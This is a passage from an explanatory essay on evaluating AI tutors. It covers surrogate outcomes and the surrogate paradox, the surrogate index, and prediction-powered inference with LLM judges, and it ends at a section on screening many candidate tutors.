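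Researchers can test Prentice's condition if they have both early and late results from the same trial. They check whether exam results differ between arms among students with equal practice scores. This requires waiting for the exam, which is one reason *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

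### How a better surrogate can mean a worse outcome

In the *surrogate paradox*, a program improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the program makes the outcome worse. Here is an invented example with 100 students in each arm.

| | Without the tutor | With the tutor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did well in practice | 40 students, average exam mark 70 | 80 students, average exam mark 58 |
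| Did badly in practice | 60 students, average exam mark 50 | 20 students, average exam mark 38 |
| All students | Average exam mark 58 | Average exam mark 54 |

The tutor doubles the number of students who do well during practice. In both arms, those students score 20 marks higher in the exam than the others. A researcher who knew only the practice results and the marks of untutored students would predict an average of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 with the tutor, a gain of 8 marks. The real effect is a loss of 4 marks, because tutored students score 12 marks lower than untutored students with the same practice results.

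The paradox can also arise when the tutor affects some students differently from others. Suppose 80 strong students gain 10 points in practice on material they already knew, so their exam marks don't change. The tutor confuses the other 20, who are weak students, and they lose 10 points in practice and 10 marks in the exam. The average practice score rises by 6 points while the average exam mark falls by 2.

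The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose first results appeared in 1989. After a heart attack, people often have irregular extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die of heart problems. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how this kind of evidence led to approval before anyone had shown that the drugs reduced deaths.

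In CAST, researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and then randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so everyone in the comparison had responded as doctors wanted. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, which summarises medical research. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs even increased deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which doctors had expected them to prevent (43 against 16). Extra beats were still a sign of danger, even though suppressing them with these drugs caused more deaths.

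### Practice scores with GPT-4

An experiment in a Turkish high school shows how misleading practice scores can be in a trial of AI tutors. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 mathematics students. Their study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, was published in *PNAS* in 2025. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

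The researchers ran four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023 for about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic. Students then worked through practice problems, and finally they took an exam with no books, laptops or AI. Every exam problem closely matched one of the practice problems. Only the practice period differed between the three arms, to which the researchers assigned whole classes:

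- The control arm had course notes and textbooks.
- The "GPT Base" arm also had a chat window much like ChatGPT. Its instructions contained the problem and told the model to help the student solve it.
- The "GPT Tutor" arm had the same chat window with longer instructions. These included the correct solution and common mistakes from teachers, and told the model to give hints without revealing the full answer.

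| | Control average | Effect of GPT Base | Effect of GPT Tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice problems | 28.4% | +13.7 points | +36.1 points |
| Exam without AI | 32.1% | −5.4 points | −0.4 points |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% relative to the control arm and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. The 95% margin of error on GPT Tutor's exam effect is about ±2.5 points, so it might have raised or lowered exam scores a little, but any exam gain was far smaller than the gain in practice.

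If each extra 10 points in practice went with an extra 5 in the exam among students without AI, the practice results would predict exam gains of about 7 points for GPT Base and 18 for GPT Tutor. Practice scores ranked the two versions correctly, since GPT Tutor did better than GPT Base on both measures, but a developer relying on them would have wrongly concluded that both versions were better than a textbook.

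Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. Students' most common message to it was a request for the answer, and when the researchers sent that request themselves, the model was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered students' practice scores, but its logical errors did not clearly lower their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had been studying the faulty solutions, they should have repeated the mistakes on the exam. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, though they should be easier to spot. Both results suggest students copied the answers without working through them.

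Students' opinions would have been a poor surrogate too. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than other students, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better in the exam when they had not.

The unaided exam was much more informative than the practice scores, and the researchers had its results on the same day. A developer who wants an early outcome should therefore test students after taking the tutor away. But an exam at the end of a lesson is still a surrogate for one a year later, because it can't show how much students forget or whether the harm from four sessions lasts.

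### The surrogate index

A single early measure can easily miss a second path, so researchers often combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method that uses past data to decide how much each one should count. For the tutor, it would work like this:

1. Find records of earlier students that include several early outcomes and the exam a year later. None of these students needs to have used the tutor.
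2. Fit a model that predicts the exam result from the early outcomes and from facts about students before the course, such as past grades. The prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Run a new randomised trial of the tutor and collect the same early outcomes.
4. Use the model to predict each student's exam result, then compare the average prediction in the two arms.

In the simplest version, the model gives each early outcome a fixed weight. The estimated effect on the exam is then the tutor's effect on each early outcome multiplied by its weight, added up. With invented numbers in SD:

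| Early outcome | Weight from past data | Tutor's effect in the new trial | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz without AI | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| Homework handed in | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Practice score | 0.10 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Estimated effect on the exam | | | +0.09 |

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that nothing hidden influenced who got the tutor, which random assignment ensures. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early outcomes together. *Comparability* means that students with the same early outcomes and background would get the same exam results on average in the old records as in the new trial. Without the tutor's exam results, no analysis of the two datasets can test the three assumptions together. If surrogacy or comparability fails, the method still correctly estimates the tutor's effect on the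 predicted exam result, but the prediction may be wrong.

Measuring more early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible. If a course raises wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, a mathematics test alone misses two of the three paths. More measures may not remove the problem of hidden traits such as motivation, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a variant of the method for that case.

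### The test on a job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s programme that helped people on welfare in California find work. A randomised trial in Riverside had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control arm, with nine years of employment records. The programme raised the share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points on average over the 36 quarters. The researchers tried to estimate that figure using only the early Riverside records. They learned the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

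For comparison, they also tried simply assuming that the early effect would last.

| Quarters of early data | Assuming the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Actual effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, while the simple assumption gave an estimate nearly twice as large because the programme's effect faded. The index was also more precise than the full nine-year measurement. Athey and colleagues report that its standard error was 35% smaller, because a prediction leaves out ups and downs in people's later lives that are unrelated to the programme.

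That precision is real only if the assumptions hold. With only one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6, which was precise but badly wrong. People in the programme went on to work more than control participants with the same first-quarter record, so Prentice's condition failed. By six quarters, that difference had almost disappeared.

The comparability assumption failed its test even at six quarters. People in Riverside later worked slightly less (1.1 points) than people elsewhere with the same early record. The index may have stayed accurate despite this because a gap that is the same in both arms cancels out when researchers subtract one arm's result from the other's. A change in how strongly early work predicts later work would make it inaccurate. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with any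 effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

GAIN was also a fairly easy test. The early outcomes included employment itself, and the first six quarters covered a sixth of the period the researchers wanted to predict. A week of practice scores covers about a fiftieth of the tutor's year, and the practice scores are not part of the exam. Researchers needed nine years of data to learn that six quarters were enough for GAIN. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers can choose from it.

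### What online platforms have learned

Large internet companies have far more experience with this problem, since some run over 10,000 experiments a year, most of them much shorter than the period the companies care about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities had learned. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run, though its size often changes. For example, a notification badge at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the effect later fell to 2.5%.

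*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examines 200 experiments at Netflix. The decision to launch a change after two weeks of data would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but agreement can be high even when a method can't tell which changes work. If 90 of every 100 changes made no detectable difference at either date, always predicting "no effect" would be right 90% of the time. The comparison also stops at two months, so it doesn't show how well early data predict outcomes after a year. The paper still concludes that testing more ideas quickly is probably worth the loss in reliability.

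The platform experts also said that elaborate indices seldom beat the short-run version of the final outcome, such as this week's visits as a guide to visits in six months. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the right decision. By that standard, even carrying the early effect forward worked in GAIN, because it correctly showed that the programme helped, though it estimated the size of the effect badly. A school deciding whether the tutor is worth its price needs the right size as well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a case where the index did improve decisions. After the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue, whereas targeting customers by their short-term revenue did not detectably beat existing practice.

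The exceptions, where early and late effects go in opposite directions, tend to involve products that attract people now and disappoint them later. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the reverse and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to users without the change. An AI tutor that hands out answers resembles the clickbait, because it makes today's session easier and more successful but later results worse. The usual agreement between early and late effects on platforms is therefore less reassuring for tutors than it first appears.

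### When a new AI breaks the old link

The weights in a surrogate index reflect how earlier students got their results. Before chatbots, a student who scored 90% on homework had usually done the work, so the score was good evidence of knowledge. A student with a chatbot can score 90% without reading the question. An index based on the old records would still give homework a large weight and would predict a large gain in exam scores.

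Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in buying, so clicks predicted sales. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who aren't interested, so a prediction based on clicks would overestimate its sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce this error, because people who were tricked into clicking soon leave. For the tutor, adding a quiz taken without AI should reduce the error in the same way.

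Replacing the old records with data from an earlier AI tutor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues tested two tutors that used the same model, in the same school and on the same problems, and differed only in their instructions. With GPT Base, a gain of 13.7 points in practice came with a loss of 5.4 points in the exam. A developer who applied that ratio to GPT Tutor's practice gain would have predicted a loss of 14 points in the exam, but the measured change was −0.4. If new instructions can change the link between practice and exam results this much, a new model can too.

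Sigerson and colleagues report that platform experts generally prefer to learn the link between early and late outcomes from past experiments rather than from user records. Researchers compare the effects on the early outcome with the effects on the late one across many completed trials. Since both effects come from randomized trials, differences in motivation between students can't be mistaken for an effect of practice. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary user records often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, and sometimes got the direction wrong.

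Few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn the link between early and late outcomes this way, and developers of AI tutors have probably run even fewer. A developer could start to accumulate these experiments by following the students in each short trial until the exam, but the link might not hold for the tutors in use by then.

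## Combining a few human results with many cheap scores

A developer who can afford to test the new tutor with even a few people can measure how wrong a cheap score is for them, then use that error to correct the scores for everyone else. The developer can do this instead of relying on a link learned from earlier students.

Suppose 10,000 students each have one conversation with the tutor, and the developer wants to know how many could pass a quiz the next day without AI. Quizzing everyone would cost too much, so the developer quizzes 200 students picked at random. An LLM judge reads all 10,000 conversations and predicts whether each student would pass.

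### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023 to combine these two kinds of data. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Average the proxy's scores over the cases with no human result. The judge predicts that 70% of the other 9,800 students would pass.
2. Compare the proxy with the human results where both exist. The judge predicted that 72% of the 200 quizzed students would pass, but only 60% did, so it was 12 points too high.
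3. Subtract that error from the first average. The corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%.

Let *Y* be the human result and *F* the proxy's score, with *N* cases that have only a proxy score and *n* that have both. The estimator is:

estimate = average of *F* over the *N* cases + average of (*Y* − *F*) over the *n* cases

It is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the 200 students are a random sample and the judge's average error on them is a fair estimate of its error on the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give its variance:

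variance = Var(*F*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *F*)/*n*

Adding more scores from the judge shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how much the judge's error varies from case to case, not on its average size. A judge that scored every student exactly 12 points too high would be as useful as a perfect one. But if the errors vary more than the quiz results, the correction adds noise, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that PPI can then be less precise than the human results alone.

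A weighted version, often called PPI++, fixes this:

estimate = average of *Y* over the *n* cases + λ × (average of *F* over the *N* cases − average of *F* over the *n* cases)

The judge gave the quizzed students 72% and the others 70%, which suggests that the random draw happened to pick slightly stronger students. The formula therefore lowers the quiz result of 60% by a fraction λ of that two-point gap. Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The most precise choice is λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*F*)]. If the correlation between the judge's predictions and the quiz results is 0.6, λ comes to about 0.65 here and the estimate to 58.7%. Writing ρ for that correlation, the variance becomes:

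variance = Var(*Y*)/*n* × [1 − ρ² × *N*/(*N* + *n*)]

With unlimited cheap scores, the bracket shrinks to 1 − ρ², so *n* human results give the same precision as *n*/(1 − ρ²) human results alone. At a correlation of 0.6, 200 quiz results give the same precision as 200/0.64, or about 312, without the cheap scores. The margin of error on the pass rate falls from ±6.8 points to ±5.4.

The table shows how informative 200 human results are when combined with unlimited proxy scores, if the proxy scores are as spread out as the human results.

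| Correlation | Plain PPI | Weighted PPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 312 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

Dorner and colleagues proved that when both scores are pass or fail, no unbiased method can produce a more precise estimate from the same randomly sampled data. Generating more cheap scores doesn't remove the limit either. With 1,000 conversations in total, the 200 quiz results already give as much precision as 281 would alone.

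Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured a gain of about this size when estimating how many of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding LLM scores for 60,000 queries to human labels for 30 cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what human labels for 48 queries would give on their own. The LLM scores cost $946, but scoring 3,000 queries worked almost as well as scoring 60,000.

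Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 LLM judgments to rank three versions of a working search system. The raw LLM scores could not separate the versions. The corrected scores put them in an order that a live experiment later confirmed, with the top version raising daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging because sales reflect real customers' behavior, though a random guess would order three versions correctly one time in six.

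Prediction-powered inference (PPI) removes the judge's bias only relative to the human result. If that result is an expert's rating of a lesson, PPI doesn't correct for the difference between the ratings and how much students learn.

### The factor-of-two limit

LLM judges help least when the program they are testing is as good as they are. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the program it evaluates, then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human results, cannot exceed one half. Adding the judge's scores can then at most double the effective number of human results.

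For example, if a program gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge misclassifies 10 of the 100, the judge makes as many errors as the program it is checking.

| What the judge flags as wrong | ρ² | What 200 human results are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten wrong answers and ten right ones | 0.44 | 360 |
| Five wrong answers and five right ones | 0.20 | 249 |
| Nothing | 0 | 200 |

If the judge makes as many errors as the program, half of the answers it flags are fine even in the best case, and only a person can tell which ones. At best, such a judge comes closer to doubling the value of the human results as programs get closer to perfect, but it never more than doubles it. A judge that makes half as many errors as the program could at most quadruple that value.

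The researchers checked the limit on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a judge model answered each question itself and marked other models right when they gave the same answer. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 replaced experts in choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two in every case except when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often far below two, even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts raised the gain, to slightly above two for Llama 3 70B. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved.

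The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as the task itself. If checking is much easier, a judge can be right more often than the program and reduce the number of human results needed by more than the limit allows. In the quiz example, a judge with a correlation of 0.6 would be correct for about 81% of students, well above the 60% who pass, so the theorem doesn't apply. The tutor's developer is limited by the correlation instead. A judge that reads one conversation probably can't predict an exam a year later nearly as well as a quiz the next day. At a correlation of 0.3, 200 exam results would be worth only as much as 220 without a judge.

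### Why high agreement does not ensure a correct ranking

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that the judge is useful. One of the three judges in the table above is useless, even though all three agree with the truth 90% of the time.

High agreement can also hide bias. A judge that agrees with people in 90% of cases can overstate or understate a program's average by up to 10 points if its errors all go the same way. Suppose tutor A succeeds with 80% of students and tutor B with 85%. If every error on A counts a failure as a success, and every error on B counts a success as a failure, the judge gives A 90% and B 75%. With agreement *r*, the judge is guaranteed to rank two programs correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). Leading models are often only a few points apart, and Dorner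 and colleagues calculate that agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee their ranking.

Their experiment shows that this can happen in practice. Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, graded the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024 and ranked them in a very different order from the true one. Whenever the judge had the wrong answer, it marked correct answers wrong. On two-choice questions, if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, the ranking reverses completely, because each additional correct answer is another disagreement with the judge.

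In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) shows how the same problem can produce a false research finding. The data were 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics that Arawjo picked because trained raters scored them almost equally (*p* = 0.47 for any difference). A panel of six LLMs also scored every essay. On a random 30 essays per topic, its agreement with the raters was 0.66, on a scale where researchers call anything above 0.61 "substantial". Yet a standard test on the panel's scores found a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), mainly because the panel scored one topic too high. When PPI was applied with the same 120 human scores, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays for people to score, the corrected test gave a false alarm 5% of the time, which is the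 intended rate.

In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

### When the human result comes from a trial

In the quiz example, the developer estimates an average for students who all had the tutor. A trial estimates the difference between two arms, and only one arm has conversations with the tutor for the judge to score. Suppose a trial has 400 students in each arm, and the developer also has unlimited logs from other students using the tutor. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the exam, the variance of the treatment arm's average falls by 36%. The variance of the control arm's average doesn't change, so the variance of the difference falls by only 18%, which is equivalent to having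 488 students per arm instead of 400. To reduce it further, the developer needs a cheap score for untutored students as well, such as homework marks from similar schools.

The cheap cases must also come from the same population as the costly ones, or the estimate will be biased:

bias = λ × (average of *F* in the cheap cases' population − average of *F* in the trial's population)

Logs of real conversations qualify if the developer picks trial participants at random from the tutor's users and doesn't change the tutor in between. They may not if the trial recruits volunteers. If the judge scores ordinary users 10 points higher than people similar to the volunteers, and λ is 0.65, the estimate will be 6.5 points too high.

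Simulated conversations generally don't qualify. Simulated users differ from people in how they write and how often they succeed, so the judge's average score for them will probably differ too. Arawjo also notes that if an LLM sees only the tutor and predicts how a student would fare, it makes the same prediction for everyone, which can't correlate with differences between real students. Arawjo cites work by Broska and colleagues suggesting that simulation could help if each simulated person is modelled on a particular participant, but adds that this needs separate validation. If the model uses only facts recorded before the trial, its prediction is something researchers know about the participant in advance, like a starting test score.

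### Adjusting for what researchers knew beforehand

Researchers have long used starting scores to make trials more precise, by a method called *covariate adjustment*. For the tutor:

adjusted effect = gap in average exam scores − β × gap in average starting scores

Suppose the treatment arm beats the control arm by 4 marks in the exam but was already 2 marks ahead, by chance, in the starting test. If each extra mark in the starting test predicts 0.7 extra marks in the exam, the adjusted effect is 4 − 0.7 × 2 = 2.6 marks.

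This is the weighted PPI formula with β in place of λ. Both methods correct an average that is hard to measure by a fraction of the imbalance in one that is easy to measure. PPI needs thousands of extra cases to estimate that imbalance, but a trial needs none because random assignment makes the expected gap in starting scores zero. The variance again falls to 1 − ρ² of its former size, so a starting test with a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of students a trial needs. The score must come from before the random assignment, because adjusting for practice scores during the trial would subtract part of the tutor's effect.

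Drug developers extend this by training a model on people who received the control treatment in earlier trials. The model predicts how each new participant would fare without the drug, and researchers adjust for that prediction. According to *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026), the US drug regulator recommends adjusting for variables likely to predict the outcome. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) reports that such predictions would have removed 9% to 15% of the remaining variance in an Alzheimer's trial. A similar gain would reduce the number of students needed in a tutor trial from 390 per arm to between 330 and 355. If the model predicts badly, researchers lose the expected reduction in sample size, but the comparison stays valid.

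Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tried an ordinary LLM as the predictor. In one test, they reanalysed a trial in which publishers made randomly chosen papers free to read and researchers counted citations three years later. GPT-4o mini read pairs of abstracts and picked the paper that would get more citations, and each paper's score was its number of wins. In one setting, adjusting for these scores improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers to the trial. The analysis of 1,248 papers cost $70. Asking the LLM about one case at a time worked badly. When asked this way in another dataset, it predicted that none of about 1,000 defendants would be arrested again.

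Lowe and colleagues also tested the method on a large trial of an algebra tutoring program, where the data already included students' scores on a readiness exam. They conclude that LLMs help mainly by turning text into numbers, and only sometimes through general knowledge. For an AI tutor, this suggests an LLM would add more by reading students' earlier written work than by guessing from their age and past grades.

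### Modelling the judge's errors

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It uses the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of real passes it recognises) and *specificity* (the share of real failures it recognises):

estimate = (share the judge passes + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge correctly identified 113 of the 120 students who passed the quiz and 49 of the 80 who failed. Its sensitivity is then 0.94 and its specificity 0.61, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 56.4%. This equals the weighted PPI estimate with λ set to 1 divided by the Rogan–Gladen denominator, or 1.8 here. The best weight was 0.65, so chance differences between the quizzed students and the rest move the Rogan–Gladen estimate too much. Its weight grows as the judge gets worse, although it should shrink.

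*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three pairs of chatbots, with 400 to 500 human votes per pair, and gave each method only 10% of the votes. The 90% confidence intervals for the share of votes a chatbot won were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 27 to 30 with weighted PPI. But by the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, were so weak on these pairs that even the best method seems to have gained nothing over using those votes alone. The raw judge scores did worse still, and for some pairs their intervals never contained the true value.

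Judges this weak are not unusual when the target is human preference. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of about 55,000 human votes. If the votes were evenly split two-way choices, that would be a correlation of about 0.37 and a gain of 16%. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and using the judge only in those cases.

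A judge's error rates can differ from one program to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring them once and reusing them for every program can reverse a comparison. A judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1 is 1 if the judge is perfect and 0 if it is useless. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, this measure for Mistral Large as the judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. One biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models favored the wrong one with high confidence. A developer comparing two tutors therefore needs human results for both, especially if one writes more persuasively than the other.

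Modelling the judge's errors can still help certify that a program's failure rate is below a limit, as *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows. If the limit is 5% and the judge flags 80% of real failures and 10% of good answers, it would flag 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 13.5% of answers from a program exactly at the limit. A program passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer than that. The test also allows for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. With a poor judge, that uncertainty makes the test less powerful than one using the human labels alone.

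In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a plausible range based on the human labels. This cut the average squared error by up to about 9%, or by roughly 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. A 30% cut is equivalent to having about 43% more human labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But if the range is wrong, it introduces a bias that more data does not remove, so weighted PPI becomes more accurate with enough data.

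### Choosing which cases people check

A developer can also use the cheap scores to decide which cases to test with people. Suppose the judge gives each student a probability of passing. The developer can sort the students into ten groups by that probability, quiz the same share of each group, chosen at random, and average the groups' results, weighted by group size.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) replayed this simple procedure on existing sets of human judgments and found that it captures most of the benefit available from the scores. Adding the best PPI-style correction afterwards reduced the squared error by only a further 1% to 5%, because the quizzed students already match the others on the judge's scores and there is little imbalance left to correct.

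More elaborate schemes use part of the budget for a pilot, then collect more human results from the groups where those results vary most. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a cautious version lowered the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on human preferences. Its 95% confidence intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Using the judge's confidence to decide where to collect human results can also backfire, because those results may vary a lot even where the judge's confidence is high. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, instead measured how well a judge agrees with people, and improved precision by up to 41% over random sampling.

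Very small samples cause trouble for all these methods. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its sample-size formulas became unreliable below 20 human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each program and refuses to report results below 15. Arawjo also advises against using a judge if the squared correlation (ρ²) is under 0.2, and suggests aiming for at least 0.4, where each human label is worth about 1.5 labels used without a judge. But with 30 labels, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.79, so the true gain in effective sample size could be anywhere from about 10% to 165%.

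Developers also have to keep the human results separate from the data they use to improve the judge. A judge tuned on the same cases makes fewer errors on them than on new ones, so the correction is too small. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated a similar mistake by fitting the predictor to the same 200 labels it used for the correction. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Fitting on one part of the labels and correcting on another raised this to 94%.

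A more precise score for each program may not help a developer pick the best one. Liu and colleagues found cases where a method lowered the error in individual scores but chose the best system less often. The choice depends on errors in the differences between programs, which can be large even when each score is fairly accurate. If two tutoring programs are tested with the same students or questions, some of the errors in their scores cancel when the developer compares them. A method that picks different cases for each program loses that advantage.

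## Choosing among many candidates with a limited number of participants

An LLM can write a hundred versions of an AI tutor in an afternoon by varying the tutor's instructions, exercises and responses to mistakes. But testing them all against one control arm would take more than 39,000 pupils, because detecting a gain of 0.2 SD requires 390 pupils per arm.

Scientists who use AI report a similar imbalance. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. Codreanu told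 Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

### Screening with a cheap score

A developer with more AI tutors than it can test on pupils can score them all with a proxy, such as an LLM judge or simulated pupils, and run a trial only on those that score highest. How much this helps depends on how closely the proxy scores match the tutors' real effects on pupils.

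Suppose the tutors' true effects on exam scores follow a bell curve. Measure each tutor's quality by how many SD it lies above the average tutor (these are SD across tutors, not across pupils). If the proxy and the truth have a correlation of ρ, a tutor that scores 2 SD above average on the proxy is on average only 2ρ above average in truth. For the top scorer among *k* tutors:

expected true quality = ρ × expected highest of *k* random draws

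If tutor quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 tutors is on average about 2.5 SD above the mean. A perfect check would identify that tutor, but the tutor with the highest score on a proxy that has a 0.3 correlation with quality would average only about 0.75 SD above the mean.

| Candidates screened | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Perfect check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
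| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 4.86 |

Doubling the proxy's correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 helps slightly more than increasing the number of candidates from a hundred to a million. A perfect check on three tutors picked at random would also work better than screening a hundred with the 0.3 proxy.

Weak proxies are much more useful for drawing up a shortlist. If the developer uses the 0.3 proxy to keep the top 16 of 100 tutors and then finds the best of those with a perfect check, the result is about 2.15 SD above average, compared with 1.77 for 16 tutors picked at random. A perfect check of all 100 would give 2.5. The shortlist comes fairly close to that even though it includes the very best tutor only about 40% of the time, because several others are nearly as good.

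These figures assume that the correlation is as strong among the top scorers as among the rest, which may not hold if the developer has trained the tutors to score well on the proxy. The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ. If the tutors' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 SD of pupils' exam scores, a tutor 2.5 standard deviations above the average raises scores by an extra 0.25 SD. If the LLM has written a hundred near-copies whose effects have a standard deviation of only 0.01 SD, choosing among them with even a perfect check adds only 0.025 SD.

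AI systems already screen their own ideas for researchers. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) describes a doctoral student who asked Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses, how to attack a protein involved in cancer. The system first interpreted the question backwards, and she and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting it. It then ran overnight, produced 108 strategies and discarded 107. When she repeated the request weeks later with the time and budget limits of a doctorate, it returned no viable hypothesis.

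The examples so far make it hard to tell whether this sort of screening picks candidates that work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that a Stanford researcher chose two existing drugs to test against liver scarring and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of the researcher's did. But if the five drugs had been divided between them at random, both of the drugs that worked would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

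### Dividing pupils among the finalists

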